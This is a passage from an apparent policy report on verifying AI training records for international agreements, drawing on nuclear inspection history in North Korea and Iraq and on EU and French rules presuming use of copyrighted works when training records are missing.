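Detailed declarations make lying harder. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that if a state reports only its total number of missiles, inspectors have to know about many of its bases to prove the total false. If it reports the number at each base, a visit to one base may be enough.

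AI developers could use the same method. A developer could commit to a list of all its models and training records on the day an agreement started, and open an entry only when someone questioned that model. Competitors and foreign governments would not see the other entries.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In both nuclear archaeology and checks of AI training records, an inspector compares a declared history with the evidence it should have left. The AI check can be much more precise when the record is complete. Anyone who repeats a step of Gensyn's OPEN-1B run should get exactly the published result, whereas Fetter's reactor method has a margin of about 10 per cent.

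Without records, however, an AI inspector is far worse off than a nuclear inspector. Radioactive traces accumulate in a reactor's graphite whether or not the operator keeps any files, but the chips in Shavit's design would save evidence of training only because someone had added logging to their firmware.

Nuclear accounting also relies on material being in only one place at a time. All the uranium that enters an enrichment plant must leave as product or tails or stay in the pipes, so stolen product leaves a gap in the accounts. Copying a model leaves no such gap, so a developer could show inspectors every model on its list and keep an identical set on drives in another country.

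Weights are also easy to alter. A developer can round them to fewer digits or train them a little further, which gives the file a new hash but may barely change what the model can do. Fetter conceded that a state might be able to disguise the evidence in uranium tails, but thought doing so would be burdensome and might attract attention.

Uranium tails contain more protactinium each year, but model weights do not change with age, so a file saved in 2024 is identical to a copy made in 2026. The date attached to the file is unreliable because anyone can change it. Fetter wrote in 1993 that experts can often date old paper records from the ink and fibres, but that someone could alter computer files "easily and without detection". The National Research Council agreed that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate, and training records are all electronic.

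If a model can describe an event that nobody could have predicted, some of its training must have taken place after that event. A model that can't describe recent events may still be new, because a developer can train a new model entirely on old data. To show that a model existed before a certain day, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a hash published at the time or copies that other people downloaded.

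Accounting for computing power is closer to the nuclear case, and percentage errors cause the same problem. By Shavit's figure for the Nvidia H100, 100,000 of the chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If inspectors accounted for all but 2 per cent of that, the rest would be enough for about 63 training runs at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Even one of those runs could supply an entire country, because a model can be copied without limit.

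Baker was fairly optimistic about applying nuclear experience to AI, and concluded that with enough preparation the main difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. That conclusion covers monitoring new training on chips with built-in verification features, not reconstructing runs that finished before monitoring began. Baker also notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive.

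### Models trained before an agreement

Thousands of AI models would already exist when any agreement on training began, many of them without full records. The signatories would need a baseline declaration of these models, partly to stop developers from passing off new models as old. The draft treaty also sets a lower limit for further training of models that predate it. Inspectors could not enforce that limit without knowing which models it covered and what state they were in when the agreement began.

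The nuclear precedents suggest what such a declaration would need to contain:

- **The models:** a list of every model above an agreed size, with a hash of its weights and the location of each copy.
- **Their origins:** when each was trained, on what data and with how much compute, and whether it began as a copy of another model.
- **The surviving evidence:** commitments to any remaining checkpoints, data, code and logs, along with bills or other documents held by outside companies.
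- **The hardware:** how many AI chips the developer owned and what they had been doing.
- **The gaps:** which records are missing, and why.

A developer could not list a future model's hash in advance, because computing the hash requires the finished weights. If inspectors later found a model whose hash was not on the list, the model would be new, altered, or an old one that the developer had failed to declare.

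Altered copies would need their own rule, because their hashes would not match the list. The developer could give inspectors the listed original and a record of the changes, and the inspectors could repeat those changes to see whether they produced the copy. This would work for models modified after the agreement began, when developers would know they had to keep such records.

A hash of a model's weights made on the first day of an agreement proves that the weights existed that day, but it can't verify the months of training that produced them. If the developer has deleted the intermediate checkpoints, nobody can rerun the segments of training between them. Repeating the whole run would be as expensive as the original and, judging by Jia and colleagues' tests, would probably produce different weights.

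Even a complete set of old files would be weaker evidence than a record made under the agreement. The developer would already have the final weights when it committed to the files, so it could construct a false history that ends with those weights. Documents from outsiders would be more convincing. For example, a cloud company's bill could confirm how many chips the developer rented and when, but not what data it used.

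Developers will often have innocent reasons for gaps in their records. South African officials kept good accounts of HEU and poor ones of depleted uranium because only the HEU seemed valuable, and they could not have known that inspectors would later need both. AI developers have similar reasons to keep a finished model and delete the checkpoints and logs that take up storage. South Africa still had its depleted uranium, so inspectors could take the missing measurements years later, but they cannot measure a deleted checkpoint. A developer that deleted old files to save money could submit the same baseline declaration as one that deleted them to hide a forbidden dataset.

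## When inspected states had to prove their declarations: North Korea and Iraq

In 1993 the IAEA reported to the UN Security Council that it could not verify North Korea's account of its plutonium. In 2003 UN inspectors told the Council that they could not verify Iraq's account of its chemical and biological weapons. Both states had to declare what they held and help inspectors check it. Laboratory measurements contradicted North Korea's declaration, while much of the doubt about Iraq concerned weapons it had destroyed without adequate records. After the invasion of Iraq that year, a long search found no hidden stockpiles.

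### The IAEA's standard of proof

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign a safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors may report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without proof that diversion took place.

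Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the negotiators chose this wording because they doubted inspectors could ever prove diversion. Inspectors are more likely to find signs of weapons work than a finished bomb.

The rule stops short of presuming guilt, because a finding under paragraph 19 describes only what the agency could not establish. The Board must also consider how much assurance the inspections have provided, and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. Carlson argues that the Board would need enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not before concluding that a state had diverted material. It could not infer that the purpose was a weapon just because the purpose was unknown.

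The burden of proof shifts to a state when it has failed to declare something. In Carlson's account, the Board initially presumes that the omission may be part of a plan to divert material, and the state has to show that it is not. States can succeed in this. The Board considered undeclared nuclear work in South Korea in 2004 and in Egypt between 2005 and 2008, and although it regarded both breaches as very serious, it did not find either country in non-compliance. Carlson attributes such failures to declare partly to poor training and weak national regulators. An undeclared enrichment plant would be much harder to explain in this way.

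On Carlson's reading of the agreements, refusing to cooperate can itself be non-compliance, because it prevents the IAEA from finding out whether diversion has occurred. The IAEA's members have never agreed on definitions of "diversion" or "non-compliance", although its Board had found six states in non-compliance by 2022.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it submitted an initial report on its nuclear material. It said it had extracted a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from an experimental reactor at Nyongbyon.

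To extract plutonium, a plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. This leaves liquid waste that still contains traces of plutonium. Chemical separation does not change the mix of isotopes, so the plutonium extracted from a batch of fuel should have the same mix as the traces in its waste. If plutonium-239 made up 97 per cent of the declared plutonium but only 95 per cent of the traces in the waste, at least some of the waste would have come from other fuel, and the plutonium from that fuel would be missing from the declaration.

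Inspectors took samples of both the plutonium and the waste. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that discrepancies began to emerge in July 1992. The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel or the waste. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), its director general, Hans Blix, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". There should have been another batch of waste to match the plutonium, and more plutonium to match the waste. The analysis suggested several extraction campaigns instead of one, but it could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

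The missing waste was a better search target than the missing plutonium. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but extracting each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials visit two places that the agency suspected of holding waste. The officials concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. The other appeared to be a one-storey building containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had hidden. Other pictures showed that workers had tried to disguise another apparent waste site nearby by covering it with earth, removing the road, and planting trees and shrubs.

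The IAEA first asked for an informal visit to take samples at the building and the covered site. When that failed, it formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, a measure it had never used at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both places were military and objected that the agency was using information from a third party. The IAEA answered that military status did not exempt a site and that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

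On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The director general's report had based non-compliance on the refusal of access. The Board separately found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. It did not find that North Korea had built a weapon. The Board made both findings about Iran in June 2025, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

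Without the samples, North Korea's refusal would have been ambiguous, because a government can have other reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of a military building. The samples pointed to a particular secret, which gave the IAEA a specific reason to visit those two sites and North Korea a specific question to answer. If the sites had held no nuclear waste, new samples could have helped North Korea's case.

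North Korea never accepted the measurements. In a memorandum for a 1995 treaty conference, the DPRK (1995) called the discrepancies a deliberate fabrication by IAEA staff. The country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, but the test did not show how much plutonium it had left out of its 1992 declaration.

### Iraq's duty to disclose

Iraq's obligations were broader and came from the settlement that ended the 1991 Gulf War. Security Council resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq had to disclose everything, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would verify the disclosures, and the weapons would then be destroyed or removed under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme.

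Iraq instead decided to keep two-thirds of its operational force of banned missiles, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999). Later in 1991 it secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons, which it admitted the following March. Iraq said it did this because the items would have complicated and prolonged the inspections, according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). Destroying them in secret had that effect anyway, because inspectors could not establish how much Iraq had destroyed or when.

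Inspectors had the most success accounting for missiles, which leave solid wreckage. They dug up engine remains from 83 of the 85 imported missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. With help from the supplier's records, they eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles Iraq had imported. Chemical and biological agents were much harder to count after disposal.

Iraq also lied about whole programmes. Until July 1995, it denied having had any biological weapons programme. It then admitted to the programme but denied having put the agents into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons ready for use, and handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm. UNSCOM had to revise earlier favourable conclusions, which it had generally based on Iraq's word. It also reported that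 Iraq had often falsely claimed that documents were lost or destroyed.

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned items or declare that it had met its obligations. UNSCOM objected that this would reverse the system the Security Council had set up. Iraq controlled access to the most important information, so putting the burden of proof on inspectors would make serious errors likely.

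After inspectors left Iraq that December, a panel of experts reviewed their work for the Security Council. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported that the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes had gone, although important questions remained. The panel accepted that some uncertainty was inevitable when inspectors tried to prove that a whole country contained no easily hidden items; how much to accept was a policy judgement.

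Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, sent inspectors back to Iraq and demanded a "currently accurate, full and complete declaration". Iraq delivered more than 12,000 pages on time. UNMOVIC (2003), the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, found little significant new information in the parts about banned weapons.

### How items became "unaccounted for"

Inspectors checked Iraq's weapons mainly as in nuclear accounting, by subtracting the items used, lost or destroyed from the items acquired. The table gives examples from UNSCOM's 1999 report and from *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* by Blix (2003), who then headed UNMOVIC.

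| Item | Iraq's account | What inspectors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells filled with mustard agent | 550 lost soon after the Gulf War | No trace of them |
| R-400 bombs, for chemical or biological agents | More than 1,000 destroyed by Iraq alone | About 500 could not be accounted for because of the state of the remains |
| Chemical bombs used against Iran | 19,500 | An Iraqi air force document gave 13,000 |
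| Anthrax | About 8,500 litres, all destroyed in 1991 | No convincing evidence of destruction, and strong signs that Iraq had made more |
| The nerve agent VX | 3.9 tonnes, never put into weapons | Breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads |

Iraq's declaration and the air force document gave totals for the bombs used against Iran that differed by 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix said that, without evidence to the contrary, inspectors had to assume that these quantities were unaccounted for. If the air force document was complete, Iraq had ended the war with 6,500 more bombs than its declaration implied, and it could have hidden, lost or destroyed them since. If the document left out some attacks, the extra bombs might never have existed.

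Inspectors had stronger grounds for suspicion about some other items. Blix said Iraq appeared to have kept at least some anthrax after the date it claimed to have destroyed it all, and that this anthrax might still exist. UNSCOM had recovered about a dozen mustard shells in 1997 and 1998 and found that the mustard agent inside was 94 to 97 per cent pure, so Iraq could not dismiss the 550 lost shells by saying that their contents must have decayed.

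Iraqi officials argued that nobody can prove a negative and that Iraq deserved the benefit of the doubt. Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council*, replied that a court may acquit a person accused of having illegal weapons if there isn't enough evidence, but that a state which had used such weapons needed to present solid evidence that they were gone. Such evidence could include budgets, letters of credit, transport notes, destruction records or interviews with people who could speak without fear. UNMOVIC sorted the open questions into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do about each. If evidence was still missing, Blix said, inspectors could conclude only that the absence of an item was "not assured".

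### How governments read the gaps

On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the earlier reports contained no claim that weapons remained in Iraq but did not exclude the possibility. UNMOVIC was not presuming that Iraq had banned items, or that it had none. "Presumptions do not solve the problem," he said. Iraq had given inspectors access to every site they wanted to visit, but had not provided enough evidence to settle the old unanswered questions.

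RFE/RL reported that American officials used the briefing to argue that Iraq was in breach and must face the "serious consequences" threatened in resolution 1441. Other Council members wanted inspections to continue. Both positions were compatible with what Blix had said, because Iraq could breach its duty of disclosure by failing to account for weapons, whether or not they still existed.

US Secretary of State Colin Powell went further, saying of the discrepancy over anthrax, "This is evidence, not conjecture" (Fox News, 2015). The inspectors had evidence that Iraq's account was unreliable and that some anthrax might remain, but not that Iraq still possessed it. The governments also had reasons for suspicion besides the missing records. Blix noted that member states had supplied information about hidden missiles and mobile biological laboratories.

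Inspectors reached a firmer view of Iraq's nuclear programme, even though some technical documents were missing there too. The IAEA had removed all of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material by early 1994 and had put together a coherent picture of the programme. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived the programme.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

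The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country, questioned captured officials and studied government documents. The group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concluded that Iraq's capability to produce weapons of mass destruction had essentially been destroyed in 1991. The group found no evidence that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles after that year. It also judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions.

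Rihab Taha, who had run Iraq's main biological weapons plant, told interrogators that her staff moved anthrax to a bungalow near a presidential palace in April 1991. According to The Washington Times (2005), they later treated it with chemicals and dumped it on land surrounded by barracks of the Special Republican Guard. The Iraq Survey Group reports that they said they hadn't declared this mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime they had dumped anthrax within sight of the palace. If Taha's account is right, Iraq had no hidden anthrax from this batch, but the people who knew that were afraid to provide the evidence.

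Much of this history depends on interviews with prisoners who had reasons to protect themselves. The investigators checked the interviews against documents and other witnesses, but acknowledged that many detainees avoided sensitive subjects. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told the US Senate in October 2004 that some questions about retained stocks had no definitive answer. He judged that no such stocks existed.

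Iraq had not become compliant. The group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild weapons of mass destruction once sanctions ended, and it found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km. Before the war, UNMOVIC had reported that two of Iraq's new missiles had flown beyond the 150 km limit in tests. Inspectors could find those violations because they had missiles and test data to examine.

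### What the two cases can support

The IAEA's measurements suggested that North Korea had made plutonium it had not declared. Plutonium decays so slowly that any such material must still have existed somewhere. Some of the evidence against Iraq also contradicted its declarations, such as the VX traces, which suggested that it had lied about what its warheads once contained. But the traces could not show that any VX remained, because Iraq could have destroyed it. Similarly, evidence that a developer's deleted model once existed would not show that a copy survived.

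Gaps in Iraq's accounts had led inspectors to a correct conclusion in 1995. That April, UNSCOM reported that Iraq had not shown a legitimate use for materials suited to making biological weapons, and concluded that there was a high risk Iraq had used them for that purpose. Iraq admitted to the programme within three months. UNSCOM had evidence of unexplained materials, and its conclusion was about a past programme. In 2003, governments drew a conclusion about what Iraq still had, more than a decade after it said it had destroyed its weapons.

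That history is the best argument that suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had misled inspectors for four years, denied an entire weapons programme and falsely claimed that documents did not exist. It had also chosen to destroy weapons without supervision, which left it open to later doubt. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had welcomed inspectors. An inspector who accepted Iraq's word in 1994 would have been wrong, so inspectors had good reason to ask for more evidence in 2003. Iraq's past conduct justified keeping the files open and continuing the inspections, but it could not show whether the missing weapons still existed.

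The cases of North Korea and Iraq cannot establish how often a presumption based on missing records would be wrong, because they do not show how often honest states have missing records. Suppose inspectors examine 100 states, ten of which have hidden weapons. Nine of those ten have missing records, and so do 30 of the 90 honest states. Inspectors who treated missing records as proof of hidden weapons would accuse 39 states and be right about nine of them, or 23 per cent. If only three of the honest states had missing records, the inspectors would accuse 12 states and be right about nine, or 75 per cent.

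North Korea and Iraq are also unusual because their disputes became international crises. Carlson mentions less serious cases of undeclared nuclear material that IAEA staff resolved without involving the Board. An estimate of the error rate would have to include those cases and any states that successfully hid weapons while keeping convincing records.

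## Laws and bills on training records and what their absence proves

In 2003 the Security Council had no agreed rule on what Iraq's missing records proved, so each government drew its own conclusion. A legislature can set such a rule before a dispute arises, and a court can order both sides to produce evidence. In Europe, legislators have taken up the problem mainly because of copyright. A novelist who suspects a company trained a model on their books can prompt the model but cannot see the training data.

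The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, is the only binding law among the European texts discussed here. A French bill has passed the Senate but not the National Assembly. In a resolution, the European Parliament has asked the European Commission to propose legislation, but the Commission may decline.

### A presumption based on compute

Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, regulators presume that the model has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must then test it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

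The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that, despite reaching the threshold, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The provider has to substantiate this argument, and the Commission can reject it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, training data, test results and number of users.

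The Commission may change the threshold as technology advances. Its November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act dealt mostly with deadlines for high-risk uses of AI and did not change Article 51.

Article 51 bases its presumption about what a model can do on a known amount of training compute, not on a missing record, and exceeding the threshold is legal. But the training record can decide whether the presumption applies. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above. Both runs produce model files of the same size, so the Commission would depend on the provider's own token count unless it had other evidence.

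### What providers must document

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model. According to the Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026), an opinion from France's highest administrative court, the documentation must cover the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained and selected them, and the compute used. Providers give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

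The public gets only a summary of the training content. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), the French National Assembly's committee report on the bill, quotes the Commission's template for this summary. For material collected from the web, providers list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

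A provider that had collected text from two million domains would therefore name only 200,000 of them. A poet with a small website would probably not find it on the list, whether or not the provider had used the poems.

ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*, a trade-press article from May 2026, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The AI Office's power to impose fines was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. A provider with no documentation can therefore be fined for a procedural violation, but the Act does not let a court infer what the missing documentation would have contained.

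These documents are also much weaker evidence than commitments made during training. A provider can write its account of the data after the run, and must update it later. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish a hash of the data beforehand, keep checkpoints or let anyone repeat part of the run. The AI Office can demand more information and evaluate the model, but if the provider left a dataset out of its documentation, there may be no earlier version to compare it with. A requirement to publish a commitment before training would help.

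### The European Parliament's request

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on generative AI and copyright by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026). Paragraph 24 of the resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls on the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that a provider had used protected works, either to train its model or to answer users' questions, if the provider had not fully met the resolution's transparency duties. A provider that lost such a case would also pay the rights holder's reasonable legal costs.

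Those duties go well beyond the AI Act. The Parliament wants an itemised list of every protected work used in training and detailed records of how companies collect material from the web. A provider that followed the Commission's template and named the top 10 per cent of domains would still not have provided that list.

The word "fully" makes the proposed rule severe. If a provider used a million protected works and listed all but one, the resolution, read literally, would let any rights holder invoke the presumption, even one whose work the provider never used. But the preamble says the presumption should apply only "under certain conditions", so a future law could be narrower.

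The rule would also be hard to apply to a dishonest provider, because a court cannot tell whether a list is complete without knowing what the provider used, which is the fact in dispute. A provider that left pirated books off a convincing list might avoid the presumption, which would clearly apply if it had published nothing.

An earlier draft of the resolution called for an irrebuttable presumption, which would have treated a provider as having used a work even if it could prove that it had not. Communia's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* welcomes the change as more proportionate and legally sound. Communia, which campaigns for wider public access to culture and knowledge, otherwise criticizes the resolution and doubts that the Commission could turn the resolution's sometimes contradictory positions into a coherent law.

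### What triggers the French presumption

Senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues introduced the French bill in December 2025. Under the version in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a rights holder in a civil case would need an indication (*indice*) making it plausible that the AI provider used the work. The indication could come from how the provider developed or deployed the system, or from what the system produced. The court would then presume that the provider used the work unless the provider proved otherwise.

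The Conseil d'Etat thought a single indication could be enough, and that almost any kind of fact could count as one, including a model's answers, an expert's analysis, a scientific article, a provider's public statements or documents that emerged in a foreign lawsuit.

Suppose a chatbot reproduces two pages of a novel almost word for word. The novelist sues the chatbot's provider and submits the pages. If the judge finds it plausible that the provider used the novel, the provider has to show that it did not. The provider can ask for a court-appointed expert to examine its data under rules that protect trade secrets. The judge then weighs the evidence from both sides.

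A provider that failed to disprove use could still win because, as the Conseil d'Etat stressed, the bill creates a presumption of use, not of infringement. An exception in EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. The judge would have to decide separately whether the exception covered the novel. The EU's Court of Justice is considering a Hungarian case about whether the exception applies to training a chatbot on press articles, with a ruling expected in early 2027, according to Maurel's report.

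The French trigger, unlike the Parliament's, requires the rights holder to produce evidence pointing to a particular work. Without that evidence, even a provider with no training records would face no presumption under the French bill. A provider that had published a full list could still face one if its model reproduced a novel that was not on it.

In Bothorel (2026), *Amendement N° AC9*, the French deputy Éric Bothorel proposed connecting the two approaches by not applying the presumption to providers that met the AI Act's transparency duties. Those duties require only a summary, so a provider could have met them and remained exempt even when its model recited whole chapters of a book the provider had not listed.

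Bothorel's *Amendement N°AC6* (2026) would have made a missing record one of three conditions that a rights holder had to prove: that the work resembled the system's known training data, that the system could reproduce distinctive parts of the work, and that the provider had no documentation showing that it had excluded the work. Both amendments failed.

### The bill's progress

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, after adopting several suggestions from the Conseil d'État. The Conseil had found no conflict with the French constitution and concluded that France could legislate because EU countries set their own rules of evidence.

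One of those suggestions concerned companies that build products on someone else's model. The original bill applied only to the provider of the AI system, who might never have seen the training data. Under the Senate's version, a rights holder can also sue the model's provider from the start.

The National Assembly's culture committee approved the Senate's text unchanged, but deputies ran out of time to debate it in June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026). On 18 November the committee backed a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The bill was on the Assembly's agenda the next day, but deputies ran out of time again, and *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (Journal du Net, 2026) reported no new date. Only the Senate has therefore passed the bill.

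### The rights holders' case

Rights holders argue that they cannot enforce a right when only the other side knows whether anyone has infringed it. In December 2025, organisations from publishing, music, film, the visual arts and the press issued a joint statement, *En s'inspirant des travaux du ministère de la Culture, le Sénat propose* (2025), welcoming the bill as a way to improve transparency. The Conseil d'Etat accepted that only providers hold the relevant information and that they may keep it as a trade secret.

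The right to opt out depends on the same information. A newspaper can tell AI companies not to use its articles, but Maurel notes that it has no practical way to check whether they comply. He also expects the presumption to work mostly outside court, because providers that might have to prove they did not use a work would keep better records and buy more licences. Few such licences exist outside the press, where *Le Monde* has an agreement with OpenAI and Agence France-Presse has one with the French developer Mistral.

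French copyright law already presumes that the person whose name appears on a published work is its author. That presumption is usually right because publishers rarely print the wrong name. The accuracy of a presumption of use would depend on the evidence that triggers it.

Maurel gives pirate libraries as one example, citing American court proceedings which established that Anthropic had taken millions of books from them. Suppose a developer downloaded five million pirated books and trained on one million. The download would be an indication that it had used all five million, so the presumption would be wrong about four million. If the developer had kept a list of the books it trained on, it could easily correct the error.

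Maurel would also allow images "in the style of" an artist to trigger the presumption, and mentions the imitations of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli that spread online in 2025. Such images are weaker evidence than a page of text that a model recites, because a model could learn a studio's style from fans' drawings, and the images would not show which film, if any, the developer had used.

### Proving that a work was not used

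Providers told the committee that nobody could identify one particular work among billions of items collected from the web. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, similarly argues that the bill would require an impossible proof that a work was not used, and would lead to many more lawsuits. Maurel replied that a company is responsible for knowing where its materials come from, as in other industries, and that the high cost of suing would deter weak claims.

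His first reply works better for future models than existing ones. The bill would apply to cases already before the courts, so some providers would need records they deleted before they had any reason to keep them.

For a new model, a developer could make it much easier to prove that a document was not used in training by committing to the list of documents beforehand. The developer hashes every document, sorts the hashes and builds a Merkle tree over them. Suppose the sorted hashes are 12, 45, 60 and 83, and the disputed book has the hash 50. The developer reveals 45 and 60 and shows that they are neighbours in the tree. If an expert has confirmed that the list is sorted, 50 cannot be in it. For a billion documents, the proof takes about 60 extra hashes.

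A missing hash would prove only that one exact file was not on the list. A different edition of the book, or a copy with one comma changed, would have another hash, so the expert would also have to search the text for matching passages. Even then, a model could recite a famous paragraph it had learned from reviews and quotations. The court would also need to check, by re-running the training or some other method, that the developer had trained on the committed data.

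Other critics accept a presumption but think the bill requires too little evidence to establish it. In *Amendement N° AC15* (2026), the deputy Prisca Thevenot proposed requiring several serious indications that agree with each other. That would be closer to ordinary French civil law, under which judges may infer a fact from circumstances that are "serious, precise and concordant". The bill requires only one indication that makes use plausible, which is clearly a lower test. The Conseil d'Etat found this test acceptable because a provider can answer the evidence and the judge still considers the whole case, but that is less reassuring for a provider whose records are gone.

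The industry has also warned that some companies might withdraw their models from France, although *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that the industry named none. Mistral was among the bill's opponents in November, according to *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (Satellifacts, 2026).

### Without a court that can order disclosure

A French judge unsure about a model's training could appoint an expert and order further investigation. The AI Office can demand documents and fine a company that refuses. States in a dispute over training usually have no court with comparable powers, and a government can refuse access, as North Korea did.

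An agreement between states would therefore have to set its own disclosure procedure in advance. The parties could name experts, agree on an isolated computer cluster where the experts will examine the files, and set a deadline for opening a disputed commitment. They would also have to decide what happens if a state refuses, since a state that has made a commitment can still withhold the files behind it.

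The French trigger would be easier to adapt to an AI agreement than the Parliament's. It requires evidence about a particular work, much as the IAEA's samples were evidence of particular undeclared plutonium. The equivalent for AI might be a chip snapshot that matches no declared run, or a model that can describe events from after the agreement began. The Parliament's trigger would place everything a state had trained under suspicion because of one incomplete declaration, and a rival could exploit even a clerical error.

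States could also copy the distinction between use and infringement. A missing record might support a presumption that a state trained a model after the agreement took effect, but inspectors would still have to establish whether the run exceeded a compute limit or used a forbidden method. Like a company that builds on someone else's model, a state that bought or copied a model from abroad might never have had its training record. Inspectors would then need a way to obtain evidence from the country that trained it.

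None of the European rules would cover the models that governments might most want to check. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the French bill covers only civil disputes over protected works. Novelists would not see the output of a secret model in a defence laboratory, so they could not use it as evidence in court, and an agreement between rival states would have to cover such a model without relying on their lawsuits.

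## When a missing record should count as a violation

Suppose an agreement requires developers to keep training records, and one developer cannot produce the record for a capable model. Inspectors can easily establish that the record is missing, but they may never learn whether the training was lawful, and even an honest developer may be unable to prove that it was. The agreement's drafters must decide in advance which side that uncertainty will count against.

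### The case for a presumption

Developers can best preserve the evidence. They choose the data, run the machines and control the storage, while an inspector who arrives months later can examine only what they kept. Shavit argues that a developer's refusal to go through the verification steps would itself be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to treat a party that refuses to cooperate. The verifier could presume that the refusal indicates a substantive violation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. They cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for the presumption. The precedent is imperfect because the IAEA can report a state for what inspectors could not verify, even if it has not concluded that the state diverted any nuclear material.

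These comments concern refusal, so they don't cover a developer whose archive has burned down. Shavit suggests a milder response for lost hardware. If one owner loses many chips or destroys them beyond recognition, the verifier could investigate whether the owner is lying.

Keeping a record is also far cheaper than reconstructing one. Baker and colleagues price solid-state storage at $90 for 2 terabytes (TB). At that price, drives for 1,000 checkpoints of 5 TB each would cost $225,000, or about 0.2 per cent of a $100 million training run. A developer who had deleted the checkpoints would have to pay for the whole run again to reconstruct them.

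The strongest reason to presume a violation when a record is missing is that violators may otherwise gain by destroying evidence. Suppose the penalty for a forbidden training run is $100 million, and inspectors who see the true record impose it 90 per cent of the time. If the penalty for a missing record is only $5 million, and inspectors have no other way to prove the violation, a violator saves $85 million on average by deleting the record. The penalty for a missing record would have to be about $90 million to remove that advantage.

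Honest developers would face the same penalty. A $90 million penalty would cost them an average of $4.5 million per run if they lost 5 per cent of their records, or $90,000 if they lost one record in a thousand. Whether the rule is tolerable therefore depends heavily on how often honest developers lose records.

### How often a missing record would mean a violation

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation (V) when a record is missing (M):

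P(V | M) = P(M | V) · P(V) / [P(M | V) · P(V) + P(M | not V) · P(not V)]

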